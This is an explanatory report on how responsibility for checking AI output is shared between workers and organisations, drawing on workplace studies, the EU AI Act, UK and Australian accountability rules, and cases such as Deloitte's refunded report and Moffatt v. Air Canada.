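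The anxiety did lead people to check. One engineer read the output line by line because he was accountable for it, and said he worked harder with AI than without it. Another said the work would be much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code. Seven of the ten described a heavier mental load. This is some of the better evidence for the user-responsibility rule, because these engineers seem to have checked output in their normal work, over months, without a researcher watching. It also suggests that some of the time AI saves comes from not checking.

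Unclear rules made the problem worse at SoftHouse, which was still writing its AI policy. A senior programme manager had heard colleagues say they avoided AI because they didn't know what the company allowed. Others removed sensitive data before using AI or refused to connect it to other systems. Employees who can't tell which uses are safe may avoid useful ones as well as dangerous ones.

Alami and colleagues conclude that making it clear who is responsible may not be enough, since these engineers already knew. They suggest that employers set aside time for verification, keep AI-generated changes small enough to review, and give engineers someone to consult when they can't judge an output. They have not tested these measures.

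The study covers one company, and the director of its AI programme helped recruit the volunteers who took part. She knew who they were and was an interviewee herself, which may have made some people more guarded. The researchers counted a person as anxious if they expressed anxiety at least once, so ten out of ten does not mean every engineer was anxious all the time. Nobody measured how many bugs the engineers caught. SoftHouse joined the research project partly to revive its adoption of AI, so it had little reason to want these findings.

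### Tests, staged release and rollback

Many software teams try not to depend on one person noticing a mistake. They write automated tests, which run new code on known inputs and check the results against the correct ones. If a test fails, the system can block the change. In a staged release, the team gives a new version to a small share of users first. If errors rise, a rollback restores the previous version, often automatically.

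The 5 March outage shows how much this can matter. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in about six hours, or roughly a million an hour. Suppose it had released the faulty change to 1% of shoppers first, and an alarm had triggered a rollback after 15 minutes. If orders were lost at the same rate among those shoppers, the same mistake by the engineer would have lost Amazon about 2,600 orders.

Employers can also verify these safeguards more easily than they can verify that reviewers are paying attention. A release system records whether the tests ran and can block a change that fails them, but it doesn't record whether the person who clicked "approve" read the code. Blocking the change is close to what Kroll and colleagues want from a well-designed machine, which prevents a worker from skipping the safety step. Somebody still has to be responsible for the quality of the tests, but a team can improve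 them after every failure, and the improvements stay in place when its members are tired or busy.

Such safeguards have limits. A test that only checks for crashes would miss a wrong delivery time on a page that otherwise works. If an AI system misunderstands what the program should do and writes both the code and the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake and pass. Rollback works well for a new version of a program but less well for deleted data or a deleted environment, which engineers have to rebuild or restore from a backup. The October 2025 disruption also showed that the automation meant to keep a service running can bring it down.

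Amazon has been investing in this approach. Alongside the reset, Treadwell promised to invest in more durable safeguards, some using AI agents and others using fixed rules that always give the same answer. On 1 December 2026, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) announced an AWS technique for finding rare bugs in open source software by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to prove facts about a program. A senior engineer with ten minutes per change would be very unlikely to find a bug that appears once in a million runs, however much they stood to lose by missing it.

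## Rules that put the duty on the organisation

Amazon decided how many people had to review a change and how much to invest in automatic safeguards. Some laws and regulators instead require an organisation to give its staff the means to check AI output, name a senior person who answers for a system, or pay for the harm it causes. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, would go further and stop an agency from relying on human checking until it has evidence that the checking works.

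| Approach | Who must do what | Who pays for a failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Organisations assign capable people to oversee high-risk AI | The organisation, through fines | None yet, because the main duties start in December 2027 |
| Senior managers in British finance | A named executive takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches | The firm, and sometimes the executive | A fine over a failed computer migration, but apparently none over AI |
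| Named owners in Australian government | An official answers for each significant use of AI | The policy sets no penalty | Apparently no published figures on errors |
| Refunds and damages | A business stands behind what it sells or tells customers | The business | A few cases, mostly for small sums |
| Green's proposal | An agency shows that oversight works before it adopts a system | The agency, in testing costs and delay | Good evidence of the problem, little on the remedy |

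### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is that deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it on them. They must stop using the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions.

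People become scapegoats when they lack time, information or authority. Article 26 covers authority and training, which supplies some of the information, but it does not mention time. The "support" it requires could include time, but an employer might offer a helpline instead. The article also leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which could settle whether employers must provide time.

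Article 26 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

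Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers every deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on small businesses. An employer could probably comply by offering a short course. Even the stricter version might not have done much to improve checking, since the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

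Article 26 would not cover most of the errors described in earlier sections. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a chatbot that answers employees' general questions is much less likely to be high-risk than a system that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. The same is true of a chatbot that drafts a briefing. Article 26 would cover the invented case of Sarah, the manager who approved AI scores for job applicants without checking them, if her employer were in the EU.

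An employer can also appear to comply without providing real oversight. IAPP reports that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. The chart lists Sarah as the reviewer, but a regulator would need to know how many applications she reviews in an hour and how often she changes a score. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but the rejected applicant doesn't receive that money and would have to seek compensation under another law.

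### Reasonable steps in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers regime began in banking in 2016, after regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible for the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they answer for. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce the regime.

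To hold a senior manager liable, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard examines some difficulties in applying this test to AI.

Suppose a bank uses AI to draft replies to complaints, and its employees approve replies that wrongly tell 2,000 customers they have no right to a refund. Each employee has to send 120 replies in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. Under the user-responsibility rule, the bank would ask the employees why they approved the replies. The regulator can question the executive in charge about who chose the target, whether anybody checked a sample of replies against the customers' files, and what happened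 after the first customers objected.

The executive's best defence is a record of the steps taken. A compulsory course and a signed promise from every employee also create a record, and they cost much less than a lower target. A written policy helped protect the law firm Butler Snow in a similar way. The duty will therefore improve checking only if regulators refuse to treat reminders as reasonable steps.

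In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform, and many customers had trouble using their accounts. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The PRA relied on a conduct rule with a similar test, not the statutory duty. Abarca had accepted the supplier's assurances about its readiness without enough investigation. An executive who accepts a vendor's word that its AI is accurate could face the same criticism.

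However, the penalty came five years after the failure, and the failure was obvious. If one letter in 50 contained a false sentence, the regulator might never hear about it.

Neither regulator appears to have fined a senior manager over AI. Addleshaw Goddard asks whether a specific senior manager should be responsible for a firm's AI systems. The FCA has declined to write rules specifically for AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the regulators' approach "wait-and-see" and asked for guidance on the level of assurance that senior managers should have.

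The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice. The guidance covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. This matters for checking because an executive who can't tell which steps are reasonable is likely to choose those that are easiest to document.

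The rules may become clearer with AI agents, which act on their own and leave less for an employee to approve. An FCA review of AI in retail finance left the Senior Managers regime unchanged, but in *Report issued by the Mills Review* the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The financial firms' own obligations still rest with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

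A test case may come soon. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies. Meanwhile, the government wants to loosen the regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, before the House of Lords in July, that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute.

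### Accountable officials in Australia

Australian government agencies have had to name an accountable official for AI since 2024. This official puts the government's AI policy into practice across the agency, but is not by default accountable for each use of AI. The second version of the policy took effect in December 2025 and requires an accountable owner for each significant use, such as a system that could materially influence decisions about people. Agencies must also keep a register of these uses.

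When a tool has an owner, staff have someone to tell if it keeps inventing references, and reports from several users could reveal a pattern that no single user would notice. Managers would also hear about errors that users might otherwise fix without telling anyone, which was Choroszewicz's concern in Finland.

The policy sets no penalty for an owner who ignores the reports, though, so any penalty would have to come from ordinary public service discipline. Some uses also have no owner. An official who drafts a briefing with a general chatbot may be the only named person involved, and Gorman's warning about personal accountability applies fully to that official.

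### Making the organisation pay

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with the Australian government. It had been hired to review the system that penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment on robodebt. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

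The original report listed 141 references. At three minutes each, looking them all up would have taken about seven hours. At A$500 an hour, an assumed but generous rate, the check would have cost Deloitte A$3,500, or less than 1% of the fee. A consultancy that expects to lose its final payment over false references has good reason to check them, and a client can make this more likely by writing that penalty into the contract.

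Later that year, The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan. The province had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. It said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. In both countries an outsider found the errors after publication, so the buyers had evidently not looked up the references either.

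A refund puts the loss on the business that sold the work, but outsiders can't tell from the refund how the business treated its own staff. The consultancy could respond by building a citation check into every project or by dismissing the most junior person on the team.

Courts and tribunals can also make an organisation pay people who relied on its AI. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

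In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812 in damages, interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the chatbot's link, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The ruling meant that Moffatt had no duty to check the chatbot's answer, because the airline had offered it as information he could rely on.

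The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny for an airline. If only one in 50 misled customers makes a claim and each claimant wins C$812, each misled customer costs the airline about C$16 on average. Leaving a faulty chatbot running may then be cheaper than fixing it, unless bad publicity or a regulator adds to the cost.

### Proving that people can do the checking

Green doubts that naming a human overseer solves the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what most of these policies ask, because they are poor at judging whether an algorithm's output is right and often override it when they should have followed it. The policies also lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can defend such a system by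 pointing to the official who has the final say.

His remedy would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve the justification before the system goes into use. Most current policies let an agency assume that its staff will catch errors until somebody shows that they didn't.

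Much of his evidence concerns predictions that an official cannot check against a source, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. Invented references are easier to check, so a test of oversight would probably give better results for briefings than for risk scores. The results might also vary with the deadline.

Such a test need not be expensive. Suppose an agency gives ten officials 60 AI-drafted letters each, with errors planted in 12 of them, and has them work at their normal pace of ten minutes a letter. The test takes 100 hours of staff time and covers 120 errors. If the officials catch 40, the agency knows that they miss about two thirds of errors, give or take eight percentage points or somewhat more. They would probably catch a smaller share in real work, because errors are rarer there. The police trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, measured time rather than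 errors, but it shows that even a fairly small organisation can do this kind of research.

### "The risk is on you"

In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an organisation introduces an AI tool without deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. A technology company with more than 300,000 employees had added AI-written answers to the search tool its staff use to ask about matters such as leave and benefits. The researchers analysed search logs, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten people, most of whom had helped introduce or run the tool.

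One interviewee, who managed the product, said the company told staff, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." He wanted more people to use the tool, and asked how he could get them to do so if they knew that the responsibility was theirs.

Despite the warning, 13 of the 25 people surveyed said they never or rarely clicked on the tool's links to its sources. Some had asked simple questions and saw no need to. One interviewee thought colleagues trusted the answers because they came from an internal company system. Ali and colleagues warn that such trust can replace verification, and that without clear accountability the responsibility for accuracy falls on the worker.

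Clicking on the source would not always have helped. Employees complained about missing tags and scattered information, and Ali and colleagues also identify outdated articles as a cause of bad answers. If an answer about parental leave comes from an outdated article, an employee who checks the article will find that the two agree. Only the company can fix the article, as with the old wiki page that misled an engineer at Amazon. The researchers therefore recommend that companies assign each article an owner, send that person reports of poor answers, and keep human advisers available.

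The survey is too small to represent the company, and nobody measured how many answers were wrong or whether anyone lost money. It does show how easily an organisation can pass the risk to its workers. Air Canada had to pay a customer who trusted its chatbot, but this company's employees were told that they used the company's AI at their own risk. Article 26 of the AI Act would probably not change that, because a general HR assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

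### Cost, delay and divided responsibility

Duties on organisations cost money to meet, which is hardest on small employers. A bank can pay someone to check a sample of its letters full-time, but in a law practice with two partners the overseer and the user may be the same person. If regulators demand the same paperwork from both organisations, the practice may give up a useful tool or, more likely, use it without telling anyone.

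An agency or hospital that spends two years testing its oversight also delays the benefits of AI for that long. In the Spanish experiment, the AI assistant helped family doctors overall, despite its wrong suggestions. The delay is a reason to keep the tests short and to require the most evidence where a mistake is hard to reverse, but not to skip them.

The most serious objection to making the organisation responsible is that nobody inside it may feel responsible. If the employer pays for every error and never asks who made it, a self-interested employee has nothing to lose and stops checking. Some engineers at SoftHouse checked AI code more carefully because they had to answer for it. In *Lacey*, two law firms each left the checking to the other, and the same could happen among employees if the company has a duty that none of them has to carry out.

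DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, addresses this problem for AI agents in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). He accepts that organisations should be liable, but argues that they must turn that liability into preventive controls before the system acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". His main proposal is that no process should be the only one to approve and audit an action it proposed. For the bank's letters, this could mean software that blocks replies that contradict the customer's file, and a colleague who reviews a random sample.

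An employer can adopt any of these approaches and still hold its staff responsible for checking AI output. British bank employees are personally subject to conduct rules that require due skill, care and diligence, so someone who approves a false letter without reading it can still be at fault. In Ayinde's case, the High Court referred individual lawyers to their regulators and also demanded practical measures from the leaders of their profession. The AMA's proposals for shared liability leave doctors responsible for how they use AI.

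Duties on the organisation work best when they make checking easier for employees and skipped checks more likely to be noticed. In the bank example, halving the target from 120 letters to 60 would give each employee eight minutes per letter instead of four, and sampling the letters would make it more likely that someone notices when one was approved unread. With both changes in place, the bank could fairly discipline an employee who still approved letters unread. If the target stayed at 120, more of the responsibility would lie with the executive who set it.
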